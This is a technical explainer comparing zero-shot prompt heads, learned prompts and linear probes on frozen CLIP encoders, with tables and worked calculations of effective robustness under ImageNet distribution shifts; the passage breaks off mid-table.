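# Zero-shot text classifiers and trained heads on frozen CLIP encoders under distribution shift

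## What changes when only the classifier on top of CLIP changes?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that map an image and a matching caption to similar vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and showed that it could classify photographs without any labelled examples of the categories. The usual benchmark for this task is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, with about 1.28 million labelled images for training and 50,000 for testing.

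A small classifier, or head, maps CLIP's image vector to a class name. A person can make one by describing the classes in words and having CLIP's text encoder encode the descriptions. An optimiser can adjust parts of those descriptions to suit labelled images, or logistic regression can fit the head to labelled images without using language. The image encoder stays frozen in every case, but the choice of head still has a large effect on accuracy for images that differ in source or style from ImageNet's. When Radford and colleagues fitted a head to the ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, while average accuracy on the differing images fell slightly. To interpret this result, we need to know which images count as different and how much accuracy we should have expected on them.

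### From an image to a class score

Each of CLIP's encoders ends in a linear projection into a shared embedding space, after which CLIP rescales every vector to length one. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. A batch of N pairs allows N² possible pairings, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity for those N and lowers it for the other N² − N, using a loss for matching each image in the batch to its text and each text to its image.

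Nothing in this objective refers to ImageNet's classes. But choosing the right caption out of 32,768 is already a classification problem, and zero-shot classification reuses it. Replace the captions in the batch with 1,000 captions, one per class, and choose the class whose caption lies closest to the image. With g(x) for the image vector and wᵢ for the text vector of class i, the probability of class i is

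p(i | x) = exp(s · wᵢᵀg(x)) / Σⱼ exp(s · wⱼᵀg(x)),

where s is a scale that CLIP learned in pre-training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The scale turns small differences in cosine into confident predictions. If one class has a cosine of 0.30 and another 0.25, then at s = 100 the gap becomes 5, and the first class comes out about 148 times as probable as the second. Since s is the same for every class, it has no influence on which class wins, and accuracy depends only on the dot products.

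All 1,000 dot products fit into one expression. In the notation of Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, the scores are

f(x) = g(x)ᵀW,

where W has one column per class. For an embedding of 512 numbers, the size in CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, W is a 512 × 1,000 matrix. The boundary between two classes i and j is the flat surface on which (wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀg(x) = 0. Changing W moves these surfaces about and leaves every image vector where it was. So if the frozen encoder gives two images the same vector, no choice of W can tell them apart, and any difference in accuracy between two heads comes down to where the boundaries lie.

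### The heads as weight matrices

The simplest head uses one prompt template, such as "a photo of a {class}." One fills in each of the 1,000 class names and runs the sentences through the text encoder, whose outputs become the columns of W. The method uses no labelled images, and the head has no trainable parameters. Radford and colleagues call the text encoder a hypernetwork, meaning a network that generates the weights of another classifier. After computing W, one can store it and classify images without the text encoder.

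A prompt ensemble uses several templates and averages the resulting text vectors for each class. Radford and colleagues used 80 templates for ImageNet. Because the dot product is linear, each class's score is the image's average similarity to the 80 descriptions of that class, apart from the effect of rescaling the averaged vector to length one. This differs from averaging 80 sets of probabilities, and it needs no more computation at test time than a single prompt.

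Learned prompts keep the class name and replace the words around it. The text encoder works on a vector of 512 numbers for each word or word fragment. In Context Optimization, or CoOp, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, proposed, M free vectors take the place of the vectors for "a photo of a", and training adjusts them on labelled images with both encoders frozen. Column i of W is then the text encoder's output for the M vectors followed by the name of class i. With M = 4 there are 4 × 512 = 2,048 trainable numbers, and with M = 16 there are 8,192. (The 512 in this count is the length of a word vector, which only happens to match the length of the image embedding here.)

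All classes share these vectors, so the number of trained parameters does not grow with the number of classes. Training can change all 512,000 entries of W, but not independently, because a fixed text encoder computes them from 2,048 adjustable inputs. Zhou and colleagues also describe a class-specific version, with a separate set of vectors for each class. With M = 16 and 1,000 classes, this version has 8,192,000 parameters, so a learned prompt is not necessarily a small head.

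*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), which does not fit the formula because its W depends on the image. A small network, the Meta-Net, turns the image vector into another vector of 512 numbers, which CoCoOp adds to each of the M context vectors before they enter the text encoder. The scores become g(x)ᵀW(x), and the boundaries between classes no longer have to be flat. Because W changes with the image, it cannot be stored and reused, so the text encoder must process all 1,000 prompts again for each new image. The Meta-Net reduces 512 numbers to 32 and expands them back to 512, which takes 512 × 32 + 32 × 512 = 32,768 weights. Adding the 2,048 context parameters gives 34,816, the total the paper reports, so that count evidently excludes the two layers' bias terms.

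A linear probe does not use the text encoder. Every entry of W is a free parameter, so there are 512 × 1,000 = 512,000 parameters, or 513,000 with one bias per class. Logistic regression fits these parameters to predict the labels of the training images, with a penalty on large weights. Radford and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by testing a range of values on held-out images.

| Head | Columns of W | Trainable parameters |
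|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | text embedding of one sentence per class | 0 |
| Prompt ensemble | mean text embedding of several sentences per class | 0 |
| CoOp, 4 shared vectors | text embedding of learned vectors plus class name | 2,048 |
| CoOp, 16 shared vectors | same | 8,192 |
| CoOp, 16 vectors per class | same, with separate vectors for each class | 8,192,000 |
| CoCoOp, 4 shared vectors | as for CoOp, but recomputed for each image | 34,816 |
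| Linear probe | free numbers | 512,000 (513,000 with biases) |

At 16 shots (16 labelled images per class), ImageNet supplies 16,000 images. That is one image for every 32 weights of a linear probe, but nearly eight for every parameter of the smallest CoOp head. The full training set has about 2.5 images per weight of the probe. These ratios are a rough guide at best, because the penalty on large weights constrains the probe and the frozen text encoder constrains the prompt.

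A linear probe can represent the zero-shot head exactly if its weight matrix W contains the text embeddings and its biases are zero. So when a fitted probe does worse than the zero-shot head on some set of images, the cause is the W chosen in fitting, not the linear form of the classifier. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) likewise treats text-derived and fitted heads as instances of one linear readout.

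In the original CLIP experiments, slightly more than the head changes between the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe when the image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). For these models, Radford and colleagues fitted the probes to the features just before the projection into the shared space. ViT-B/16 has 768 of these features, rather than the 512 after projection, which raises the probe's weight count to 768,000. The probe can still represent the zero-shot head, because the projection is linear and can be folded into W, and because rescaling an image vector to length one divides all its scores by the same number. But the probe can also use directions that the projection discards, which the zero-shot head can't use with any prompt.

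Wortsman and colleagues write the zero-shot head and the fitted head as matrices of the same shape, W₀ and W₁, acting on the same g(x). The two can therefore be averaged into another head, (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁, where α is between 0 and 1. With a frozen encoder, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the two heads' scores.

### Five test sets that differ from ImageNet

A head fitted to ImageNet photographs should do well on other ImageNet photographs, so researchers also use test sets with images of ImageNet classes from other sources. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic ones, which alter existing images, for instance by adding noise or blur. The five test sets relevant here are all natural shifts.

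- ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set, the product of a later attempt to reproduce the first. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, attribute its shift to changes in the crowdsourcing process.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, for all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 of the classes.
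- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles. Of its classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs from 200 classes. Its makers downloaded a large number of images from Flickr and other sites and kept those that a ResNet-50, an older standard network trained on ImageNet, got wrong.

When a test set covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, evaluators normally let the head choose among those 200 alone. They drop the other 800 columns of W and take the largest remaining score, so random guessing gives 0.5% accuracy. Dropping columns can correct an error if the wrongly chosen class was among the 800, but it can't make a correct answer wrong, so restricted accuracy is always at least as high as unrestricted accuracy. To keep the comparison fair, Taori and colleagues also measure ImageNet accuracy on the matching subset of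 classes, 200 for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R and 113 for ObjectNet. This figure can differ from the model's accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

Averages over test sets need similar care because the same head gets a different average depending on which shifts are included. Radford and colleagues average over seven shifts (the five above and two sets of video frames), while Wortsman and colleagues average over only the five.

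For ImageNetV2, there is direct evidence that it is reasonable to expect equal accuracy on the original and shifted images. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified both sets about equally well. For the other shifted sets, they rely on human reviewers having checked the labels. They note that one critic found possible labelling problems in ObjectNet, though a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing for them.

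### Accuracy above expectation

Raw accuracy on a shifted test set is a poor measure of robustness, because models that are more accurate on ImageNet are generally more accurate on the shifted set too. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B has 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two sets, compared with 5 points for model A.

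Their remedy is to ask how accurate an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have been. They took 78 standard models, all trained on ImageNet alone and without special measures for robustness, from AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet) to the much more accurate EfficientNets. For each shifted test set they then fitted a curve, β, that predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. This is the baseline trend. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the curve:

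ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)).

An ordinary model has ρ close to zero. The fit for β includes no CLIP heads, so β describes only what training on ImageNet normally achieves.

Before fitting a line, Taori and colleagues transform both accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 55%. After the transformation, the standard models fall close to a straight line, which explains practically all the variation for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it for ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

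Accuracy on ImageNet-A does not follow a single line when plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, because of how its makers chose the images. Models less accurate than ResNet-50, which scores about 76% on ImageNet, score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above 76%, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fit two line segments that meet at ResNet-50, and Fang and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of some of their plots for this reason. Effective robustness on ImageNet-A therefore depends on whether a model is more or less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

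The relative robustness of a modified model f′ is its change in accuracy under shift from the original model f, τ(f′) = acc_shift(f′) − acc_shift(f). Taori and colleagues want an intervention to improve both τ and ρ, because either can mislead on its own. An intervention that sharply lowers ImageNet accuracy can raise ρ even though the model gets worse on every test set. τ can also rise simply because the model is more accurate overall, without moving off the baseline trend.

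### A trend for worked examples

Taori and colleagues explain how they construct β but give no slopes or intercepts. For arithmetic, a made-up trend will do:

logit(acc_shift) = logit(acc_ImageNet) − 1.2.

This illustration uses a trend that subtracts 1.2 from the logit of a model's ImageNet accuracy, and it is not a published fit to any test set. The subtraction multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.2), or about 0.30. A model that is right on 80% of ImageNet images has odds of 4 to 1, which the trend reduces to about 1.2 to 1, or 54.6% accuracy.

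| ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy on the illustrative trend |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31.1% |
| 70% | 41.3% |
| 75% | 47.5% |
| 80% | 54.6% |
| 85% | 63.1% |
| 90% | 73.1% |

The most accurate model that Taori and colleagues tested scores 88.3% on ImageNet and drops 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the baseline trend predicts a drop of 8.6. The actual ImageNetV2 trend therefore passes through about 79.7% at that ImageNet accuracy, which corresponds to subtracting about 0.65 from the logit. The illustrative trend represents a harsher shift than ImageNetV2, and it cannot represent ImageNet-A because it is a single straight line.

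On this trend, hypothetical model A has an effective robustness of 75 − 54.6 = 20.4 points, and model B has 76 − 73.1 = 2.9 points. Suppose model A were a zero-shot head and model B a linear probe on the same frozen encoder. Fitting the probe would then have raised shifted accuracy by one point but lowered effective robustness by 17.5 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. Model B is the better choice for someone who only has to label the shifted images.

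Effective robustness also depends on the slope of the trend. Above an ImageNet accuracy of about 65%, the illustrative trend rises by more than one point for each point gained on ImageNet. It rises by 13.4 points between 70% and 80%, so a fitted head that gained ten points over that range, and ten on the shifted set, would still lose 3.4 points of effective robustness.

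## How much robustness is lost when a linear head is fitted to ImageNet?

Radford and colleagues obtained the 9.2-point gain on ImageNet with their best encoder, ViT-L/14@336px, a large vision transformer that takes images 336 pixels wide. Its zero-shot head, a prompt ensemble, scores 76.2%. They then fitted a linear probe to the labels of the whole training set, using an L2 penalty (on the sum of squared weights). They chose the penalty's strength from the range 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. The probe reached 85.4%, matching the best published result of 2018. They estimated that the gain equals roughly three years of progress on the benchmark.

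The same change of head did little for the shifted test sets:

| Test set | Zero-shot head | Full-data probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 75.9 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 84.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 70.0 | 66.2 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2 | 57.4 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2 | 75.3 | −1.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 | −1.5 |

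Radford and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on the two sets of video frames. If we count those two changes as zero, mean accuracy over all seven shifts falls by about one point.

Much of the apparent stability comes from a gain on ImageNetV2. On the other four sets in the table, accuracy falls by 3.3 points on average. Because ImageNetV2 closely reproduces ImageNet's own test set, Radford and colleagues interpret the gain as a sign that fitting helps mainly on data close to the ImageNet distribution. The probe makes 39% fewer errors than the zero-shot head on ImageNet but 42% more on ImageNet-R, where the error rate rises from 11.1% to 15.8%.

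The losses appear much larger in the appendix of the CLIP paper, partly because its zero-shot heads use each test set's own class names. The probe can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which evaluators then have to map onto the new ones. For the "person" class in YouTube-BB, one of the video sets, they pool the scores for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver. The appendix lists 95.2% for the zero-shot head on YouTube-BB against 68.7% for the probe, and 72.3% for the zero-shot head on ObjectNet. When both heads use ImageNet's classes, the loss on ObjectNet shrinks from 6.1 points to 3.8 and the loss on the video sets disappears. Being able to rename the classes is a real advantage of zero-shot heads, but it is separate from how well a fixed set of 1,000 class vectors classifies unfamiliar images.

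### The same comparison with new code

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own implementation, on the same encoder and on the smaller ViT-B/16. (The replication is not fully independent, since Jong Wook Kim is an author of both papers.)

| Test set | ViT-L/14@336px, zero-shot | ViT-L/14@336px, fitted | ViT-B/16, zero-shot | ViT-B/16, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 68.4 | 79.9 |
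| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 62.6 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 53.8 | 52.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 48.2 | 46.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 58.4 | 57.2 |

Every change has the same sign as in the original experiment. The mean over the five shifts falls by 0.8 points for the large encoder and 1.2 for the small one.

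I would not read much into a mean change of 0.8 points, and nor should anyone who compares the two papers' zero-shot rows.

The same zero-shot head scores 70.0% on ObjectNet in the CLIP experiments, and 69.1% and 68.5% in two evaluations by Wortsman and colleagues, so differences in implementation alone can change the score on a single test set by a point or more. The drops on ImageNet-R, 3.7 points for the large encoder and 6.8 for the small one, are well above these differences.

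Wortsman and colleagues also fitted linear heads to two non-CLIP encoders. With ALIGN, a similar image–text model trained on different data, ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.4% to 85.1% and the five-shift mean fell from 74.6% to 73.1%, much as with CLIP. The other encoder, a ViT-H/14, had been trained to classify images into the roughly 18,000 categories of the JFT-300M dataset. For its "zero-shot" head, they matched ImageNet classes to JFT categories by hand and reused the existing class weights. Fitting a head to this encoder raised both ImageNet accuracy, from 72.9% to 84.0%, and the five-shift mean, from 65.3% to 67.5%, so fitting a head to ImageNet does not always reduce accuracy under shift.

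### Which features the probes use, and how they were trained

The fitted heads in the two CLIP experiments receive different inputs, because the original probe uses features from before the final projection. In ViT-L/14@336px, the projection reduces 1,024 features to 768, so the probe can use at least 256 independent directions that the zero-shot head lacks. The 9.2-point gain may therefore come partly from extra information about the image, not only from better-placed class boundaries.

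Wortsman and colleagues remove this difference by giving both heads the projected vector, so their comparison better isolates the effect of changing the head. Their fitted head still reaches 85.2% on ImageNet, compared with 85.4% for the original probe. With ViT-B/16, the two reach 79.9% and 80.2%. Discarding directions in the projection therefore seems to lower ImageNet accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most, unless another difference between the experiments hides a larger effect.

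One such difference is the optimiser. Radford and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard method for smooth problems such as logistic regression, for up to 1,000 iterations. Wortsman and colleagues used AdamW, which updates the weights after each small batch of images and needs less time and memory. They tried four kinds of regularisation (none, weight decay, an L1 penalty and label smoothing) with 64 random settings for each, and kept the head that did best on the fitting distribution. This selection did not take performance under shift into account, and neither can anyone who has only ImageNet data to choose with.

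Some heads were trained from random weights and others from the zero-shot weights. Logistic regression is convex, so the starting point makes no difference if training runs to convergence. If training stops early, a head started from the zero-shot weights will remain closer to them and may keep some of their robustness, which would make the loss from fitting look smaller than it is. This probably matters little with the full training set, because Wortsman and colleagues observe that linear heads trained on the same data converge to similar solutions.

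The original probe lost 1.5 points on the five-shift mean, and the later one lost 0.8. We would expect this difference if the discarded directions helped on ImageNet and hurt elsewhere. But the optimiser and the evaluation code also changed, and either change could explain a gap this small.

### The cost in effective robustness

A head that gains 8.6 points on ImageNet and loses 0.8 under shift has almost the same raw shifted accuracy as before but much less effective robustness, because the baseline trend predicts that such a large gain on ImageNet would come with a large gain under shift. The illustrative trend, which subtracts 1.2 from the logit of ImageNet accuracy, gives the following for the large encoder in the replication:

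For the zero-shot head:

- logit(0.766) − 1.2 = 1.186 − 1.2 = −0.014, which corresponds to 49.6% accuracy
- effective robustness = 73.4 − 49.6 = 23.8 points

For the fitted head:

- logit(0.852) − 1.2 = 1.750 − 1.2 = 0.550, which corresponds to 63.4% accuracy
- effective robustness = 72.6 − 63.4 = 9.2 points

This equals the ImageNet gain in the original experiment only by coincidence. Effective robustness falls by 14.6 points. Lower accuracy on the shifted images accounts for only 0.8 of these points, and the rise in the accuracy that the trend predicts accounts for the other 13.8.

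The calculation applies one made-up trend to an average over five test sets. A proper calculation would use a separate trend for each set, and ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes. Each head's robustness level also depends heavily on the trend. Subtracting 0.65, which roughly matches the real trend for ImageNetV2, instead of 1.2 would give 10.3 points for the zero-shot head and −2.4 for the fitted one. The fall between them, which would be 12.7 points, depends less on the trend.

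The milder trend is more informative when applied to ImageNetV2 alone, the one shifted set on which fitting helped. Given the zero-shot head's ImageNet accuracy, the trend predicts 63.1% on ImageNetV2, and the head scores 70.5%. For the fitted head, it predicts 75.0%, and the actual score is 75.8%. Effective robustness therefore drops from 7.4 points to 0.8. Fitting raised ImageNetV2 accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with the roughly 12 points expected from an ordinary model with the same ImageNet gain.

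Comparing the CLIP probe with real models leads to much the same conclusion without assuming a trend. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest ImageNet models of the time, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The results that Radford and colleagues list for it average 71.2% over the five shifts, close to the CLIP probe's 71.8%, although the probe is 9.5 points better on ImageNet-R and 9.6 points worse on ImageNet-A. Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP models fitted to ImageNet have about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models, with the zero-shot benefit "almost entirely gone".

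### From one image per class to the full training set

Fitting a probe with fewer ImageNet labels might gain some of the accuracy while losing less robustness. Radford and colleagues tested this by fitting probes to the same encoder's features with 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 128 shots (labeled images per class), and comparing them with the zero-shot head and the full-data probe. The 128-shot probe uses only a tenth of the training set.

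The results appear only in a plot, with a description of the curve's main features. The few-shot probes all have higher effective robustness than existing ImageNet models. This advantage shrinks as the number of shots and ImageNet accuracy grow, and it is mostly but not entirely gone when the probe is trained on the full training set. Accuracy under distribution shift still improves with more shots, so the high effective robustness of the probes trained with the fewest shots partly reflects their poor ImageNet accuracy.

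A probe needs 16 shots to match the zero-shot head's ImageNet accuracy, and at that point it is clearly less robust. With fewer shots, the probe is worse than the zero-shot head even on ImageNet, so a few labels do not yield a small ImageNet gain for a small loss of robustness. Radford and colleagues call this drop from zero to a few shots counter-intuitive, and contrast it with people, who improved sharply at telling cat and dog breeds apart after seeing one example of each.

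### How much a 16-shot probe loses

Zhou and colleagues report the numbers missing from the plotted curve. As a baseline for CoOp, they fitted 16-shot linear probes to four CLIP encoders, two ResNets and two vision transformers, and tested them on every shifted set in the tables above except ObjectNet. They say they followed the training method of Radford and colleagues, which would mean using pre-projection features for the two transformers. Their zero-shot head uses a single prompt.

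| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, 16-shot probe | Mean of four shifts, zero-shot | Mean of four shifts, 16-shot probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.18 | 55.87 | 40.6 | 28.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 61.62 | 59.75 | 46.5 | 35.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.05 | 59.58 | 47.8 | 36.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.73 | 65.85 | 57.2 | 46.3 |

The probes score within 2.5 points of the zero-shot head on ImageNet, and within one point with ViT-B/16, but they trail it by an average of 10.6 to 12.4 points on the shifted sets. The probe scores lower in all 20 comparisons, which cover each encoder on ImageNet and on each shifted set. With ViT-B/16 it loses 4.6 points on ImageNetV2, 11.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, 12.1 on ImageNet-A and 15.5 on ImageNet-R. The loss is largest on ImageNet-R and smallest on ImageNetV2, as with the full-data probe.

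The zero-shot head is slightly weaker with a single prompt than it would be with a prompt ensemble. Zhou and colleagues report 68.74% on ImageNet for an ensemble with ViT-B/16, and the 16-shot probe would be 2.9 points below that.

Since Wortsman and colleagues used ViT-B/16 as well, their results can be set beside these, on the same four shifted sets and with the illustrative trend:

| Head on ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts | Predicted by the illustrative trend | Effective robustness |
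|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt (Zhou and colleagues) | 66.7 | 57.2 | 37.7 | about 20 |
| 16-shot probe (Zhou and colleagues) | 65.9 | 46.3 | 36.7 | about 10 |
| Prompt ensemble (Wortsman and colleagues) | 68.4 | 59.6 | 39.5 | about 20 |
| Full-data linear head (Wortsman and colleagues) | 79.9 | 58.5 | 54.5 | about 4 |

The rows come from two codebases with different training methods, so differences of a point or two between the papers mean little. The large differences fit the curve Radford and colleagues describe. Effective robustness falls by half from the zero-shot head to the 16-shot probe, and falls again when the probe is trained on the full dataset. This second fall occurs even though the full-data probe is 12 points more accurate than the 16-shot probe on the shifted images.

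Robustness is lost differently at 16 shots and at full data. At 16 shots, the probe and the zero-shot head have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, so any reasonable baseline trend predicts nearly the same shifted accuracy for both. The loss of about 11 points is therefore a drop in raw accuracy, which users would notice on sketches or paintings. At full data, raw accuracy falls by only about one point, and the rest of the fall in effective robustness comes from a gain in shifted accuracy that the trend predicts but that does not occur. Someone who cares only about shifted accuracy loses very little by using the full-data head, and may gain if the shifted images resemble ImageNet's as closely as ImageNetV2's do.

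Adding labels removes most of the raw loss seen at 16 shots, which suggests that much of it comes from estimating 1,000 class vectors from too few images. But more labels do not restore effective robustness. A head fitted to 1.28 million labelled photographs is still no better on the four shifted sets than one built from class names, so a shortage of images cannot be the only reason that fitting to ImageNet reduces robustness.

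## Does the wording of hand-written prompts affect robustness?

A zero-shot head has no trained weights, but people write its prompts, and different wording gives different class vectors. If good wording accounted for much of the head's robustness, a comparison with a linear probe would partly measure the skill of the people who wrote CLIP's prompts. Wording changes accuracy by several points, but as long as the list of classes stays the same, it changes effective robustness by only about one point.

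### What the 80 templates contain

The class names, like the templates, need careful wording. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, and some of the names are ambiguous without an added word. For example, it has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, which Fang and colleagues list as "crane bird" and "construction crane".

The standard ImageNet templates are the 80 that Radford and colleagues used. *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, 2023) lists them all. Forty-six refer to a photograph, such as "a blurry photo of a {}.", "a photo of the small {}." and "itap of my {}." ("itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture"). The other 34 describe the object in another medium or material, including sculpture, graffiti, origami, embroidery, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and video games. They form 17 pairs, with "a" in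 one template and "the" in the other.

A template can only change predictions if it affects some classes differently from others. Suppose that adding "a blurry photo of" moved all 1,000 text vectors by the same vector t. Every class's score for an image x would then change by tᵀg(x), and the ranking of the classes would stay the same. It helps to split the text vector for class i under template k into three parts:

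vₖᵢ = cᵢ + tₖ + eₖᵢ,

where cᵢ depends only on the class, tₖ only on the template, and eₖᵢ is whatever is peculiar to the combination. "A photo of a toy terrier", for instance, could describe a plaything as well as a small dog.

Averaging over K templates leaves cᵢ unchanged and combines the template parts into one vector shared by all classes, which does not affect the comparison between them. It shrinks the third part, eₖᵢ. If the eₖᵢ were independent and equally large, averaging would reduce their variance to 1/K of its original value, so seven templates would remove 86% of it and 80 would remove 99%. The eₖᵢ of real templates are not independent, especially when two templates differ by only one article, and rescaling the vectors to length one makes the split approximate. Still, this calculation gives a reason to expect most of an ensemble's benefit to come from its first few templates.

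### One prompt against an ensemble

With ViT-B/16, bare class names score 64.2% on ImageNet. The prompt "A photo of {}." raises this by 2.7 points to 66.9%, and averaging over 80 templates adds another 1.7 points, reaching 68.6%.

With the same encoder, Zhou and colleagues obtained 66.73% for one prompt and 68.74% for an ensemble selected from the 80 templates. The three examples they quote are all in a list of seven from OpenAI's notebook, reproduced in *zero shot metadata*, a documentation page for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. If they used that list, seven templates did slightly better than all 80, which score 68.34% in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022). With ResNet-50, the selection scores 60.41% and the full set 59.81%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhou and colleagues describe the selected prompts as extensively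 tuned on ImageNet.

The same test-time tuning paper, whose own method adjusts a prompt separately for each test image, also gives the full ensemble's accuracy on four shifted sets:

| Test set | ViT-B/16, one prompt | ViT-B/16, 80 templates | Change | ResNet-50, one prompt | ResNet-50, 80 templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.73 | 68.34 | +1.61 | 58.16 | 59.81 | +1.65 |
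| ImageNetV2 | 60.86 | 61.88 | +1.02 | 51.41 | 52.91 | +1.50 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98 | 77.65 | +3.67 | 56.15 | 60.72 | +4.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.09 | 48.24 | +2.15 | 33.37 | 35.48 | +2.11 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.87 | 49.89 | +2.02 | 21.83 | 23.24 | +1.41 |
| Mean of the four shifted sets | 57.20 | 59.42 | +2.22 | 40.69 | 43.09 | +2.40 |

Unlike fitting a linear head, using the ensemble improves accuracy on every test set. The gains on the shifted test sets are also slightly larger than those of an ordinary model with the same ImageNet gain. With ViT-B/16, the illustrative trend predicts a rise of 1.7 points under shift, and the actual rise is about 0.5 points larger, so effective robustness increases by that amount. With ResNet-50, it increases by about 1.0 point.

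Most of this surplus comes from ImageNet-R. On the other three shifted sets, the mean gain is 1.7 points for either encoder, close to what the trend predicts. The templates name styles that ImageNet-R contains, such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons, which may explain its larger gain. Naming the style does not seem to be enough, however, because six templates mention sketches, drawings or doodles and ImageNet-Sketch gains only about two points. Naming a style has no effect if it moves every class vector in the same way, so it may help only where the style changes which classes look similar. Running the 46 photograph templates and the other 34 as separate ensembles on ImageNet-R would test this idea.

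Wortsman and colleagues' evaluation of the ensemble with ViT-B/16 agrees with the table to within about 0.1 points on ImageNet and three of the shifted sets. Their ImageNetV2 figure is 0.7 points higher, which is a large discrepancy compared with a gain of 1.0. Even a change in how images are resized can cause such differences. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023), which weights the templates by a score instead of equally, attributes part of its difference from the original CLIP results to a slightly different resizing routine.

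*MINT* (2025) reprints the four shifted-dataset accuracies of the ensemble of averaged hand-written prompts, so these figures are not a new measurement. It compares them with newer methods that adapt to each test image. Its own method, which adds trained vectors to the image encoder, averages 63.1% on the four datasets, 3.7 points above the ensemble. On ImageNet-Sketch, however, the ensemble scores slightly higher, at 48.24% compared with 48.16%.

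### More than a hundred prompt variants

One prompt and one ensemble are a small sample of possible wordings. Fang and colleagues tried many more on a trained CLIP model, varying four things:

- the template, which was one of the original 80, nothing at all, or between one and ten random words placed around the class name
- the source of the class names, which was the CLIP paper's list, WordNet, or both
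- the number of templates, from 1 to 80
- the maximum number of synonyms per class (one, two or four), so that "microwave" and "microwave oven" could both contribute to one class vector

Over a hundred experiments, accuracy varied substantially. Some prompt variants had higher effective robustness than the standard prompts, but all of them had much lower accuracy. Fang and colleagues found that they could get the same increase in effective robustness by mixing the classifier with random guesses.

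To see how guessing can raise effective robustness, take a head with accuracy a on ImageNet and b on the shifted images. For each image, use the head with probability λ, and otherwise pick a class at random. A random pick from 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time whatever the image looks like, so distribution shift has no effect on it. Ignoring these few lucky hits, the mixture's accuracies are λa and λb, and its effective robustness is

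ρ(λ) = λb − β(λa).

For the large encoder's zero-shot head in the experiments of Wortsman and colleagues, a is 76.6% and b, the mean over five shifted sets, is 73.4%. The illustrative trend then gives:

| Share of images on which the head is used | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.6 | 73.4 | 49.6 | 23.8 |
| 90% | 68.9 | 66.1 | 40.1 | 26.0 |
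| 80% | 61.3 | 58.7 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| 60% | 46.0 | 44.0 | 20.4 | 23.6 |
| 40% | 30.6 | 29.4 | 11.7 | 17.6 |

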